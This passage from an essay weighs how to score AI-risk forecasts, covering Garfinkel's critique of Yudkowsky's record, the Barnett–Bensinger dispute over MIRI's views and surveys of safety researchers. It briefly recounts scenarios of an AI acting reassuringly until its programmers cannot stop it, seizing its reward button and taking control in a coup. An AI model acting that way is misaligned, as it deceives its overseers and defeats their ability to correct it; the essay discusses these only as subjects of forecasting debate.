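One commenter suggested that survivors might have nothing to learn from failed forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Another replied with the example of two prisoners in a room with a device. One prisoner is 99% sure that it is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. After 12 hours without an explosion, the other has good reason to doubt that. The first commenter conceded the point. In any case, the nanotechnology forecast failed because the technology never appeared, and people could have noticed that whether or not the technology was deadly.

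Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a comment under Garfinkel's post that the method penalises people for saying anything interesting. He thought that if a critic could not write a similar post about someone else, it was almost always because that person had never made a big claim. He wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he wanted readers to correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general view a good deal of weight.

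Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. He imagined someone who announced in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but to nowhere near 50%. The person who said 50% had noticed something important but was probably still overconfident.

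Ngo and Shah then argued about whether the exact probability matters. Ngo thought a grantmaker's decision would seldom change if an expert's confidence were off by a factor of two. Shah replied with the example of pandemic prevention. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance of AI doom is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, but even at that estimate the work would lose 95% of its value.

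Ngo is right that nobody should rank forecasters by counting their known mistakes, since someone who never predicts anything would come first. A fairer comparison would count mistakes per bold claim. But a person can raise a bold possibility while giving it only a 10% probability. Ngo's argument excuses Yudkowsky for raising unusual ideas that turned out to be wrong, but it does much less to excuse how confidently he stated them.

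Bensinger objected that the visible quality of a person's reasoning matters at least as much as their record of hits and misses, because nobody can test claims about advanced AI with a simple experiment. Garfinkel agreed that analysing arguments is generally more useful than analysing people, and had done a fair amount of it, but he wrote about Yudkowsky's record because newcomers do in practice rely on trusted names. A track record is mainly useful to people who can't judge the arguments themselves, and telling them to try doesn't help. But Garfinkel's list doesn't fully serve them, because its three disputed examples are convincing only to people who have already judged Yudkowsky's arguments to be weak.

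### How Garfinkel found the examples

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long comment about what he would change. He called it "a significant oversight" not to have explained how he found the examples, because readers need to know this to judge how representative the examples are.

A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the AI risk community. He came away thinking that some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. People kept telling him that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record, which didn't fit what he had read. When the essay about dying with dignity appeared, he decided to write something public and used the first examples that came to mind.

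He had meant to present the examples as the main belief behind each stage of the career, but he realised that he could not defend this. The category was vague, his examples were probably biased, and more thought might have turned up flattering ones. He did not want to spend the time a thorough review would take, so he dropped the claim that the examples were representative and called them cherry-picked.

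This change matters because if the examples had been the main belief from every stage, they would have been close to a complete list, and a complete list of failures is damning. Habryka noticed that the later comment partly brought this idea back. He objected that the only two examples he found persuasive came from the same early stage, so they could not show a pattern across a career.

Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly supported his central claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky, and said he might remove the coherence example. He still thought people should publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. In the original post, he had warned that he had not fully read some of the works he described, and had put the chance that he would later want to correct something at about 50%.

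Garfinkel warned readers to discount the examples but didn't say by how much. To work that out, they would need to know how many predictions he had looked through and why he stopped at these. Luu, by contrast, listed every prediction he had marked in his review of Zitron, so readers could see the correct predictions as well as the wrong ones.

### What five misses prove

An invented example shows how large the discount can be. Suppose a reliable forecaster is wrong 20% of the time, an unreliable one is wrong 50% of the time, and each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others. A reader wants to know which kind a particular forecaster is.

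If someone draws five predictions at random and all five are wrong, that is a one-in-32 event for the unreliable forecaster (0.5^5) and roughly a one-in-3,000 event for the reliable one (0.2^5). Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation:

(0.5 / 0.2)^5 ≈ 98.

A reader who thought the two kinds of forecaster equally likely beforehand should now put the odds that this one is unreliable at about 98 to 1.

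Suppose a critic reads 30 predictions and publishes five that were wrong. The reader learns only that at least five of the 30 were wrong. An unreliable forecaster will almost certainly have that many misses, but a reliable one makes six mistakes in 30 on average and has at least five about 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 / 0.745, or about 1.3. The five quotations are almost no evidence that the forecaster is unreliable, though they would have justified near-certainty if the critic hadn't picked them for being wrong.

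A critic can make up for picking by finding more misses, but it takes a lot of them:

| Misses picked from 30 predictions | Chance that a reliable forecaster has at least this many | Chance that an unreliable one does | Odds in favour of "unreliable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.5% | over 99.9% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 8 | 23.9% | 99.7% | 4 to 1 |
| 10 | 6.1% | 97.9% | 16 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.95% | 90.0% | 95 to 1 |

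So the critic needs about 12 picked misses to match five random ones.

The size of the pool also matters. Five misses picked from only ten predictions favour "unreliable" by about 19 to 1. The critic's reason for stopping matters too. If the critic checked all 30 predictions and published every miss, a list of five means the other 25 were right, which favours "reliable" by about 1,300 to 1. The same list can be strong evidence against a forecaster, almost no evidence, or strong evidence in the forecaster's favour, depending on how the critic compiled it.

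Two commenters under Garfinkel's post made nearly this point, without the arithmetic. One suggested that anyone who believed Yudkowsky was wrong about everything should find it telling that Garfinkel had to go back 15 years for good examples. The other replied that this depends on how many checkable predictions Yudkowsky had made since, which nobody in the discussion had counted. Two old misses would reflect well on him if they were all a critic could find among hundreds of predictions, but they would be a large part of his record if he had made very few.

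The example also ignores that real mistakes differ in how much they matter. Garfinkel could reasonably argue for choosing forecasts by subject, on the grounds that one failed forecast of doom is more relevant to a new forecast of doom than a dozen ordinary misses would be. But choosing by subject requires including every forecast on that subject, whether it failed or not. Bensinger could think of only two technologies that Yudkowsky had raised the alarm about, nanotechnology and AI, and it is not yet known whether he was right about AI.

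Successes picked by an admirer are also weaker evidence than successes drawn at random, and in this example picking weakens them more than it weakens a critic's failures. Five correct predictions drawn at random favour "reliable" by (0.8 / 0.5)^5, or about 10 to 1. Five correct predictions picked from 30 give odds of almost exactly 1 to 1, because even the unreliable forecaster gets 15 right on average. An admirer would have to produce 20 successes out of 30 to reach odds of about 20 to 1.

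Yudkowsky's defenders most often credited him with taking AI risk seriously when hardly anyone else did. Noticing the risk early was important. But as one commenter pointed out, many clever people coming to share a worry doesn't prove it correct the way an event would. This is also a single success, which his admirers chose because it was his most impressive.

### Who may speak of a "track record"

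Garfinkel wrote in a footnote that cherry-picking from someone's forecasts is normally bad, even when the critic admits to it. He hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. A month earlier, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) had attacked those advertised successes in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. The post compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a forecaster's prestige, people must record their forecasts in advance, word them so that everyone can agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

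Yudkowsky had been mocking Metaculus, a website where people publish and score forecasts, because its users were slow to see how fast AI was moving. Jotto999 criticized him in a post that said he had "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo, who wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", agreed that Yudkowsky was being obnoxious but pointed out that none of the quotations in the post showed him claiming this. Jotto999 changed the word to "implied".

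In April 2022, after the Metaculus estimate for an advanced AI system moved about five years closer, Yudkowsky asked what the forecast would look like in three more years. He later defended himself by calling this "a successful advance prediction", because he said the question implied that the estimate would move again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre replied under Jotto999's post that if the estimate had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, thought most Metaculus users would have expected a five-year move within three years anyway.

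The site's later forecasts support artifex. The median date for its general AI question was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later March 2038. It had moved more than five years in each direction within a fairly short time, so someone who had hinted at a move either way could have claimed to be right.

When Garfinkel's list came out in June, Jotto999 shared it with approval. Bensinger accused him of a double standard for promoting unscored failures as a track record after saying that unscored successes did not count as one. Bensinger preferred a broad use of the term. He pointed out that the narrow definition would exclude both Linus Pauling's discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C from Pauling's track record, because none of them were probability forecasts. Jotto999 answered that Garfinkel's list wasn't a real track record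 either. But he argued that if someone with no scored record suggests that they have been anticipating events well, critics may point to things they said that look wrong.

That defence works up to a point. Someone who claims to be an exceptional forecaster has to support the claim, and a few counterexamples are enough to show that the support is missing. But they can't show that the person is a bad forecaster, just as a few successes can't show that someone is a good one. Garfinkel's description of Yudkowsky's record in the post as "at best fairly mixed" mostly stays within this limit. His later statement that the record suggests a "substantial bias" towards dramatic and overconfident predictions goes further. To support it, he would need to know how many dramatic predictions Yudkowsky made, how many of them failed, and how other people did on similar questions.

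Some better evidence exists, though not much. A commenter on Jotto999's post found a public registry that listed two bets Yudkowsky had lost and none he had won. He made one at even odds. In the other, he risked 1 unit to win 20, which is a sensible bet for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Even someone who judges the odds perfectly will usually lose a bet like that.

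Yudkowsky and Christiano also spent a long time looking for questions on which they clearly disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it a chance of at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano commented that he expected the result to be mostly noise. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Taking 16% as Yudkowsky's figure, the result favours his forecast over Christiano's by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. This is weak evidence, but stronger than the five picked misses in the invented example, and it came from a single question that both men had chosen before anyone knew the answer.

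## Whether MIRI staff can stand for the pessimists

Yudkowsky and Christiano both worried about AI, but they expected different things from it, so they could test their forecasts against each other. A scorer who treats MIRI's writings as every pessimist's view misses such differences, and assumes that MIRI's writers agreed with one another and that pessimists elsewhere agreed with MIRI.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) treated three MIRI writers, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, as a group. He asked whether they should now expect alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, to be easier than they used to think. He asked this because GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, usually did what people meant. Barnett recognised that the three had their own nuanced views, but he thought they had said broadly similar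 things about this.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay and the oldest text in the dispute, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever outcome its user defines. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so the user tells the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

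- An AI understands human values if it can predict how people would judge an outcome, for instance that the user would be horrified by the explosion.
- People have specified human values if they have an explicit function that rates any outcome about as well as an ordinary person would, and whose ratings they can read and use.
- An AI cares about human values if it chooses its actions in order to bring about outcomes that people value.

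Barnett treats specifying what people want as a separate achievement from understanding it. A con artist understands what the victim wants without caring about it, and an AI that understood people could also lie to them or say nothing. Its makers might then still have no ratings they could use.

Barnett claimed that MIRI's writers had expected it to be hard both to specify human values and to make an AI care about them, and that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the first problem. He was not accusing MIRI of expecting AI to be bad at understanding people, and he opened the post by begging readers not to read him that way. Anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and get an answer close to an average person's. People could soon use a later model as the function they needed to rate outcomes. Barnett granted that this would not make an AI care about the ratings,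 but he thought MIRI's writers should still become somewhat more hopeful.

### Barnett's quotations and Bensinger's replies

Barnett took his evidence from about ten years of writing. Bensinger answered most of it text by text because, he explained, critics who suspect people of rewriting their own history won't find it very convincing when those people repeat that they always believed something else.

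One text was a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in May 2016. He asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, and told a fable about programmers who build an AI to produce smiles. The AI proposes injecting people with heroin. The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs, and the AI thinks of altering brains instead. By now it can tell that the programmers would object, so it behaves reassuringly until they can no longer stop it. Barnett took the fable to mean that writing down the right goal was a main difficulty. Bensinger pointed out that the AI in the story speaks fluent English and can model its makers' psychology. He thought the lesson was that goals that look harmless while an AI is weak go wrong when a stronger AI pursues them very hard.

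Barnett quoted the sentence "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task" from a 2016 paper by Soares. He thought GPT-4 was doing this task fairly well. Bensinger read the surrounding paragraphs and understood Soares to mean a different task, in which programmers would look inside an AI, find the part that represents a person's preferences, and connect it to the AI's own goals.

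An earlier passage in the paper shows why this could fail. Suppose programmers want an AI to make diamonds and define diamond by pointing to the carbon atoms in the AI's picture of the world. The AI then learns nuclear physics, and its new picture has protons, neutrons and electrons as its basic objects instead of carbon atoms. The definition no longer refers to anything, even though the AI now knows more about diamonds. Bensinger also quoted the paper's abstract, where Soares warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended".

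In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He also said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good way for an AI to learn values and in properly connecting its choice of actions to what it had learned. Barnett took this to describe two tasks, specifying values and getting an AI to care about them, each with its own difficulties. Bensinger replied that the cauldron example shows how hard it is to define even a small task so that a powerful AI can pursue it to the limit without doing damage. He added that another sentence Barnett had quoted, about whether "the objectives we've specified are correct", came from the start of the talk, where it introduced a quotation from Russell.

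Bensinger was happy to set aside one of his own texts, a 2013 essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett argued that the essay's genie cares too much about the literal goal it received and ignores what its maker meant. Bensinger agreed with that reading, but said that some of the essay's points now seemed false or confusing to him, and that he had written it soon after first learning about the subject, before he worked at MIRI. Barnett answered that he had cited the essay because it came up when he searched for the phrase.

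They also disagreed about vocabulary. Barnett had used "value identification" and "value specification" for the problem he thought GPT-4 was close to solving. Bensinger found no results for the first phrase on MIRI's website and only a three-sentence entry on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky explained ideas about alignment. MIRI had reluctantly adopted the second phrase in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would be left if people already knew how to make an AI reliably maximise something simple, such as the amount of diamond. MIRI thought this a "smallish but nontrivial part of the problem", and Bensinger suspected that MIRI's use of the term had been "needlessly confusing".

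Barnett thought Bensinger was still rebutting a claim about understanding that Barnett had never made. After Barnett restated his definition of specifying, Bensinger replied that he did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of alignment. Barnett then quoted another Arbital page, which he assumed was by Yudkowsky. The writer says that people would ideally want a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and that as of 2017 nobody had offered a formal proposal that others had not "immediately shot down". This is good evidence that somebody at MIRI considered the function important. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 provides such a function, since the one on that page returns value "in all its glory" and Barnett's only has to match an ordinary person.

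### Different texts or different readings

Very little of this dispute comes from the choice of texts. Barnett's case would hardly change if he dropped Bensinger's 2013 essay, the short Arbital entry and the sentence that introduced Russell. Both men accepted the two talks and the 2016 paper as fair evidence of what MIRI thought, but disagreed about what the words meant.

Two of Yudkowsky's abstracts show how his emphasis could shift within one year. In *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), the abstract of the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky asks whether people who could formally write down an agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. This assumes the agent will act on the preferences it receives, so the difficulty is knowing what to write, which supports Barnett. In *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016), written for a talk in New York that October,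 he asks what could be hard about "pointing" an agent at the values people intend, which fits Bensinger's account better. But in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a partial transcript of the Stanford talk, he calls the New York talk a shorter version of the Stanford one, so he evidently did not think he had changed his position in five months.

Barnett is right that MIRI's writers treated specifying as a hard problem, and Bensinger partly concedes this with the phrase "smallish but nontrivial". Bensinger is right that none of the quoted passages presents understanding as the obstacle. They could not settle how much of the total difficulty MIRI had assigned to specifying. Soares has written that he had "long said" the lion's share of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. Barnett, paraphrasing MIRI's position, put that share at 99%. If that is right, even a complete solution to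 specifying would remove only 1% of the problem, but if specifying was half of the problem, GPT-4 would be very good news. In the 2017 talk, Soares named both tasks but gave no proportions, so a scorer who wants a number has to make one up.

The argument continued in May 2024, when Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected AI to be unable to understand human values. He wrote that the essay's Outcome Pump is not an AI, and that the essay is about how complex human values are, which determines how much people must get an AI to want. Barnett replied that he had never misread it that way. He argued that if a function already captured those values, people would only have to get the AI to care about that function, which is much simpler to point to than the whole of morality.

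Yudkowsky answered that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may find that drugging the person or seizing the button gets the same result. Barnett thought people could supervise AI well enough to prevent this. He had also said the essay portrayed "outer alignment", a term for getting the stated goal right. Yudkowsky objected that someone else had invented the term years later and that it divides the problem in a way he does not. Barnett said he was only using it as a description. By this stage they were arguing about how alignment works, so a better selection of old texts would not have helped.

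Other readers discussed why complexity mattered to Yudkowsky. One suggested that if people cannot steer what an AI ends up wanting, it is very unlikely to land by chance on something as complicated as human values. Another replied that complexity then adds almost nothing to the argument. A random pick would match a goal that takes N bits to describe about once in 2^N tries, which is about one in a billion for a goal of only 30 bits, so an uncontrolled AI would miss simple values too. On that reading, the argument hardly changes if human values turn out to be easy to specify, whereas on Barnett's reading it loses a large part of its support.

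The three writers gave much the same answer in 2023, so Barnett was entitled to address them together. Grouping them is less justified for older views. Bensinger had to infer what Soares meant in 2016, as any other reader would, and he was not yet on MIRI's staff in 2013. In October 2013, a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". That is very different from a program with a hand-written goal, so a scorer who began with this conversation would form a different idea of what people around MIRI expected.

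There was also one mistake that nobody disputed. Bensinger said he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did so early, before it could match people in general science. Barnett found support in a 2010 text in which Yudkowsky applauded somebody's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This is a real failure of foresight, though it concerns the order in which abilities would arrive. Barnett guessed this mistake explains the rest, since people who expect language to come last will not plan to use it to specify goals.

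A year after the post, Barnett wrote that it had been a mistake to reply so narrowly to MIRI. He now wanted to address a belief he thought common among people "theorizing about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong", that an AI would follow a slightly wrong goal literally, with disastrous results. One reviewer of the post agreed that this had been a general view and wrote that "we" had changed our minds between about 2007 and 2023. But if the claim is about LessWrong in 2015, quotations from three MIRI writers are only a small sample of the evidence. A scorer would need posts and comments by ordinary members, because one member's memory is a poor substitute for them.

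### How far other pessimists agreed with MIRI

Bensinger collected some better evidence himself in May 2021, when he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. To make the first question concrete, he suggested a comparison with a world in which ten thousand top researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety.

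He received 44 replies. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI not doing what people intended, and the averages were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from around 1% to around 99%. One person put 20% on the research question and 90% on the other, because they thought safety needed a great deal besides technical work. With a spread this wide, a single number for "the pessimists" leaves out most of what they thought. One reader who summarised the survey for a newsletter told people not to cite the results as experts predicting a 30% chance of doom.

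MIRI supplied few of the answers. Seventeen of the people Bensinger wrote to worked there, and only five of the 27 respondents who named an employer said it was MIRI. Suppose that all five had answered 100% to both questions. The other 39 people would still have averaged about 21% and 32%, so those five can't account for the group's level of worry. (Seventeen respondents named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too.)

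People misjudged the gap between MIRI and everyone else in both directions. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a technical failure that permanently ruined the future. Of the 19 researchers who fitted that description, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on the closest survey question. He thought the field had changed since 2017, but also that his original claim now looked doubtful. Under *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a post where people could guess the results before seeing them, one reader expected MIRI staff to average 40% on the research question and everyone else 7%. If MIRI's five known respondents were its only ones, the average for everyone else was at least three times the reader's guess.

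Bensinger noticed that survey respondents who gave high probabilities wrote far more comments explaining their answers, though he didn't know why. Quoting the comments would therefore have made the respondents as a group look more worried than they were.

Readers also learn little from a percentage about what people expect to happen. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) replied to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, listing 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, that this might look like an abrupt coup, and that no existing plan for alignment was especially likely to work without a lot of changes. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years of feeling a large impact from AI, with a real chance that it would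 take only months.

Most of his disagreements are about how events would reach that point and how much people could do on the way.

| Subject | Yudkowsky's view, as Christiano described it | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from mistakes | Experiments teach little about alignment before the one attempt that matters | Researchers can learn a lot by trial and error beforehand |
| Self-improvement | AI improves itself extremely fast before it is superhuman at other work, including safety research | AI gets gradually better at improving itself, and speeds up safety research too |
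| Imitating human thought | Nobody can train a powerful system this way | The chance that it is competitive may be close to even |
| Checking an AI's proposals | People could not verify the most important ones | Checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field |

The middle column is a critic's account, and Christiano said he might be misunderstanding Yudkowsky on at least one point. Still, the list shows where the two men would need different scores. Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry, which Christiano counted as a failed prediction. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky had been making concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them "to people more like me". A scorer who uses the small-group prediction to represent the pessimists would mark Christiano down for an idea he had rejected.

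But the count of 27 to 19 doesn't make Christiano an optimist about danger. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI may well take control, which is the claim that matters most to anyone outside the field. Several of his disagreements are about Yudkowsky's confidence or research methods, and one is about whether Yudkowsky's document was as hard to write as he said.

It is unclear how many pessimists sided with Christiano. After reading Yudkowsky's list, one commenter had privately written a list of disagreements, and was pleased to find that much of it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. If they were, the published record made MIRI's view look more widely shared than it was. On another forum, the person who posted *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky* thought Christiano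 had expressed their own feelings better than anything else they had read in this area, but that his list lacked the "rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's.

Even people who worked hard to explain AI risk could leave out something MIRI thought essential. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* recounts how Soares read drafts of a series of essays on AI risk in late 2022 and found one of the key difficulties missing. He thought there were deep reasons why training an AI to do important scientific research would be dangerous. He and the essayist needed a long exchange and a jointly revised summary before they were reasonably happy with a description of their disagreement.

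### The evidence from 2018 and 2019

All of that dates from after 2020, and Yudkowsky became openly more pessimistic in the meantime. The texts from just before 2020 are thinner, but they already show differences. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a 2019 interview, Christiano made a case for working on AI safety that did not depend on near-certain doom. He put the risk at about 10%, or somewhat more if powerful AI came soon. He thought a thorough effort might cut it to 5%, and one extra person could contribute about a thousandth of that reduction. That would give the person a 1-in-20,000 chance of averting the catastrophe (5% × 1/1,000), which he called "a good deal".

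Christiano said that 10% was "lower than lots of people who care about AI risk", but the survey nearest in time suggests he was closer to the middle than he thought. It went out in August 2020 to 135 safety and governance researchers, and the 75 who replied gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI. Their average was 23%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Bensinger's survey nine months later found higher medians, but he asked different questions of a group with more technical researchers. Christiano may have talked more often with the worried minority.

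MIRI's official writing from these years is hard to compare with that 10%. The work it still published, such as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 series on embedded agency, dealt with how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. A scorer looking for MIRI's 2019 forecasts will find few, and might borrow from the 2022 essay about dying with dignity instead. That would credit or blame MIRI in 2019 for opinions it had not yet published.

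In a late 2019 question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris wrote that many people in AI safety had "pretty different pictures of what the problem is". He asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half of the experts would think their research direction misguided. If he was even roughly right, no single research programme, including MIRI's, could have represented the field.

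In a series of posts on value learning in 2018 and 2019, Shah, a critic outside MIRI, linked to Yudkowsky's writings because they were the best explanation of a perspective Shah was arguing against. He later pointed out that this was different from claiming that Yudkowsky believed it. A scorer who recorded the linked argument as Yudkowsky's prediction would be making a claim that Shah had deliberately avoided.

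### When one author can stand for a camp

Even a single author's views are hard to sum up from one text. In November 2021 Shah drafted a summary of a long discussion between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and sent it to both to check. The draft introduced several of Yudkowsky's points as "his main argument". Yudkowsky asked people to stop using that phrase unless he had used it himself. He explained that he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized different points if asked other questions. Ngo also disowned a sentence Shah had attributed to him, which said that narrow AI systems could save the world but not destroy it.

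Shah asked Yudkowsky whether refuting one of his arguments would greatly change his overall view, or whether it was one of several independent reasons for expecting doom. A scorer should ask this too, because without an answer nobody can tell how much a failed argument should count against the person who made it. But Yudkowsky's request would make him impossible to score if people took it too far, because he could always say that a refuted argument was never the main one. Scoring a particular claim in a particular text is fairer to both sides than scoring his "view".

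An author can stand for a camp on a claim if there is evidence, from the same years, that the other members accepted it. The author's own impression of their agreement is not enough, as Bensinger's forecast of 80% showed. A survey is better, and so is a list like Christiano's, though his covers only one other person and only 2022. The verdict on the claim should apply only to the members who accepted it. If 58% of a group held a claim that turned out to be false, only that 58% should be judged wrong, even if the person who put it best was famous.

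To judge the camp's reasoning by one author's text, we need its members to have shared the author's reasons too, which is what Hanson had wanted to measure. Christiano shared Yudkowsky's fear that AI might take control, but he rejected much of Yudkowsky's account of how it would happen. An essay that Bensinger wrote before MIRI hired him also can't represent MIRI.

Someone at the extreme of a camp can sometimes represent the rest, but only if the outcome is more extreme than that person predicted. Yudkowsky expected AI's abilities to jump more suddenly than Christiano did. If they had jumped more suddenly than even Yudkowsky expected, a scorer could have concluded from Yudkowsky's texts alone that both men underestimated the speed. If they rise more slowly than Yudkowsky expected, Christiano may still have been right, and the scorer has to read Christiano to find out.

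## Whether a prominent skeptic can stand for the optimists

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI might take control, but both thought it might. Risk optimists may have even less in common, because they only need to agree that a catastrophe is unlikely. In a simple version of the pessimists' case, powerful AI will arrive fairly soon, arrive too suddenly for people to correct their mistakes, and be hard to direct. An optimist only has to doubt one of these claims, and before 2020 different optimists doubted different ones.

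### Three reasons to expect no catastrophe

Brooks doubted that AI would come soon. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, Brooks (2014) called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might produce AI "with the intentionality of a lizard". In an interview published in 2018, he told the writer Martin Ford that he was not afraid of superintelligence because no machine was yet anywhere near as good as an insect.

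In his 2019 interview, Hanson expected AI to matter enormously but not to take over in one leap. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made a related argument in early 2020, which a reader summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*. Etzioni listed warning signs that would appear before human-level AI, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. The reader added that putting such systems to practical use would require first solving limited versions of the safety problem.

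Others thought that AI would do what people wanted. In *Remarks on AI* (2017), Daniela Rus, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, wanted to reassure people who feared the technology. She said that AI "is just a tool", incredibly powerful but not inherently good or bad. If so, the outcome depends on the people who use it. Rus gave no probability of a catastrophe, so the speech is better evidence of why she was optimistic than of how low she put the risk.

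Brooks and Rus both used the word "tool", so a scorer who searched for it would group them together. But Brooks meant that machines would have no goals of their own for a very long time, and Rus meant that people decide what machines are for.

| Reason | Author and year | Author's words | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not come soon | Brooks, 2014 | Not in "the next few hundred years" | Fast progress towards general AI |
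| AI will come gradually | Hanson, 2019 | "a big fraction of the world when it shows up" | One project leaving all the others far behind |
| AI will be easy to direct | Rus, 2017 | "just a tool" | Capable systems pursuing goals that nobody gave them |

Someone can hold more than one of these reasons. Hanson had two, since he also thought AI was at least a century away. But the same event can weaken one reason and strengthen another. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023 and usually did what people meant, that counted against the belief that AI was centuries away and in favor of the belief that it would be easy to direct. GPT-4's release had little bearing on whether one company would get far ahead of the rest. That year, a scorer would have marked the optimists down if Brooks represented them and up if Rus did.

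Averaging the optimists' views makes the problem worse. Suppose that a catastrophe requires all three of the pessimists' claims to be true, and that each of three optimists doubts a different claim, giving it a 5% chance and the other two a 90% chance each. All three optimists put the chance of catastrophe at about 4% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). But the average probability they give each claim is about 61.7%, and multiplying those averages gives a chance of catastrophe of about 23% (0.617 × 0.617 × 0.617). Recording the majority view on each claim would be worse still. Two of the three optimists accept each claim, so a scorer would attribute the pessimists' entire case to three people who all reject its conclusion.

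Critics make a similar complaint about the pessimists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to answer people who say their work will destroy the world, but could find "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They have a point, as the disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky show. But a pessimist's text usually describes something that could happen, so a scorer can ask how many other pessimists expected it. Optimists predict that something will not happen, and one optimist's text may not cover the others' reasons for thinking so.

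### How Brooks marked his own predictions

Scorers like Brooks because he put dates on his predictions. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the observation that people underestimate how long new technologies take to spread. He promised to review his predictions about cars, robots, AI and space flight every January until 2050.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains how he scores his predictions. Each has one or more dates. "NET 2030" means no earlier than 2030, "BY 2030" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050. When a date passes, he colours the prediction to show whether it was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has never altered the original predictions, only added comments beside them. After eight years, he judged that they had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic".

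Brooks answers "No and yes" to the question of whether he saw large language models coming. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers about it. ChatGPT became the big thing in 2023, and the paper behind it dates from 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea that the big thing would be language models.

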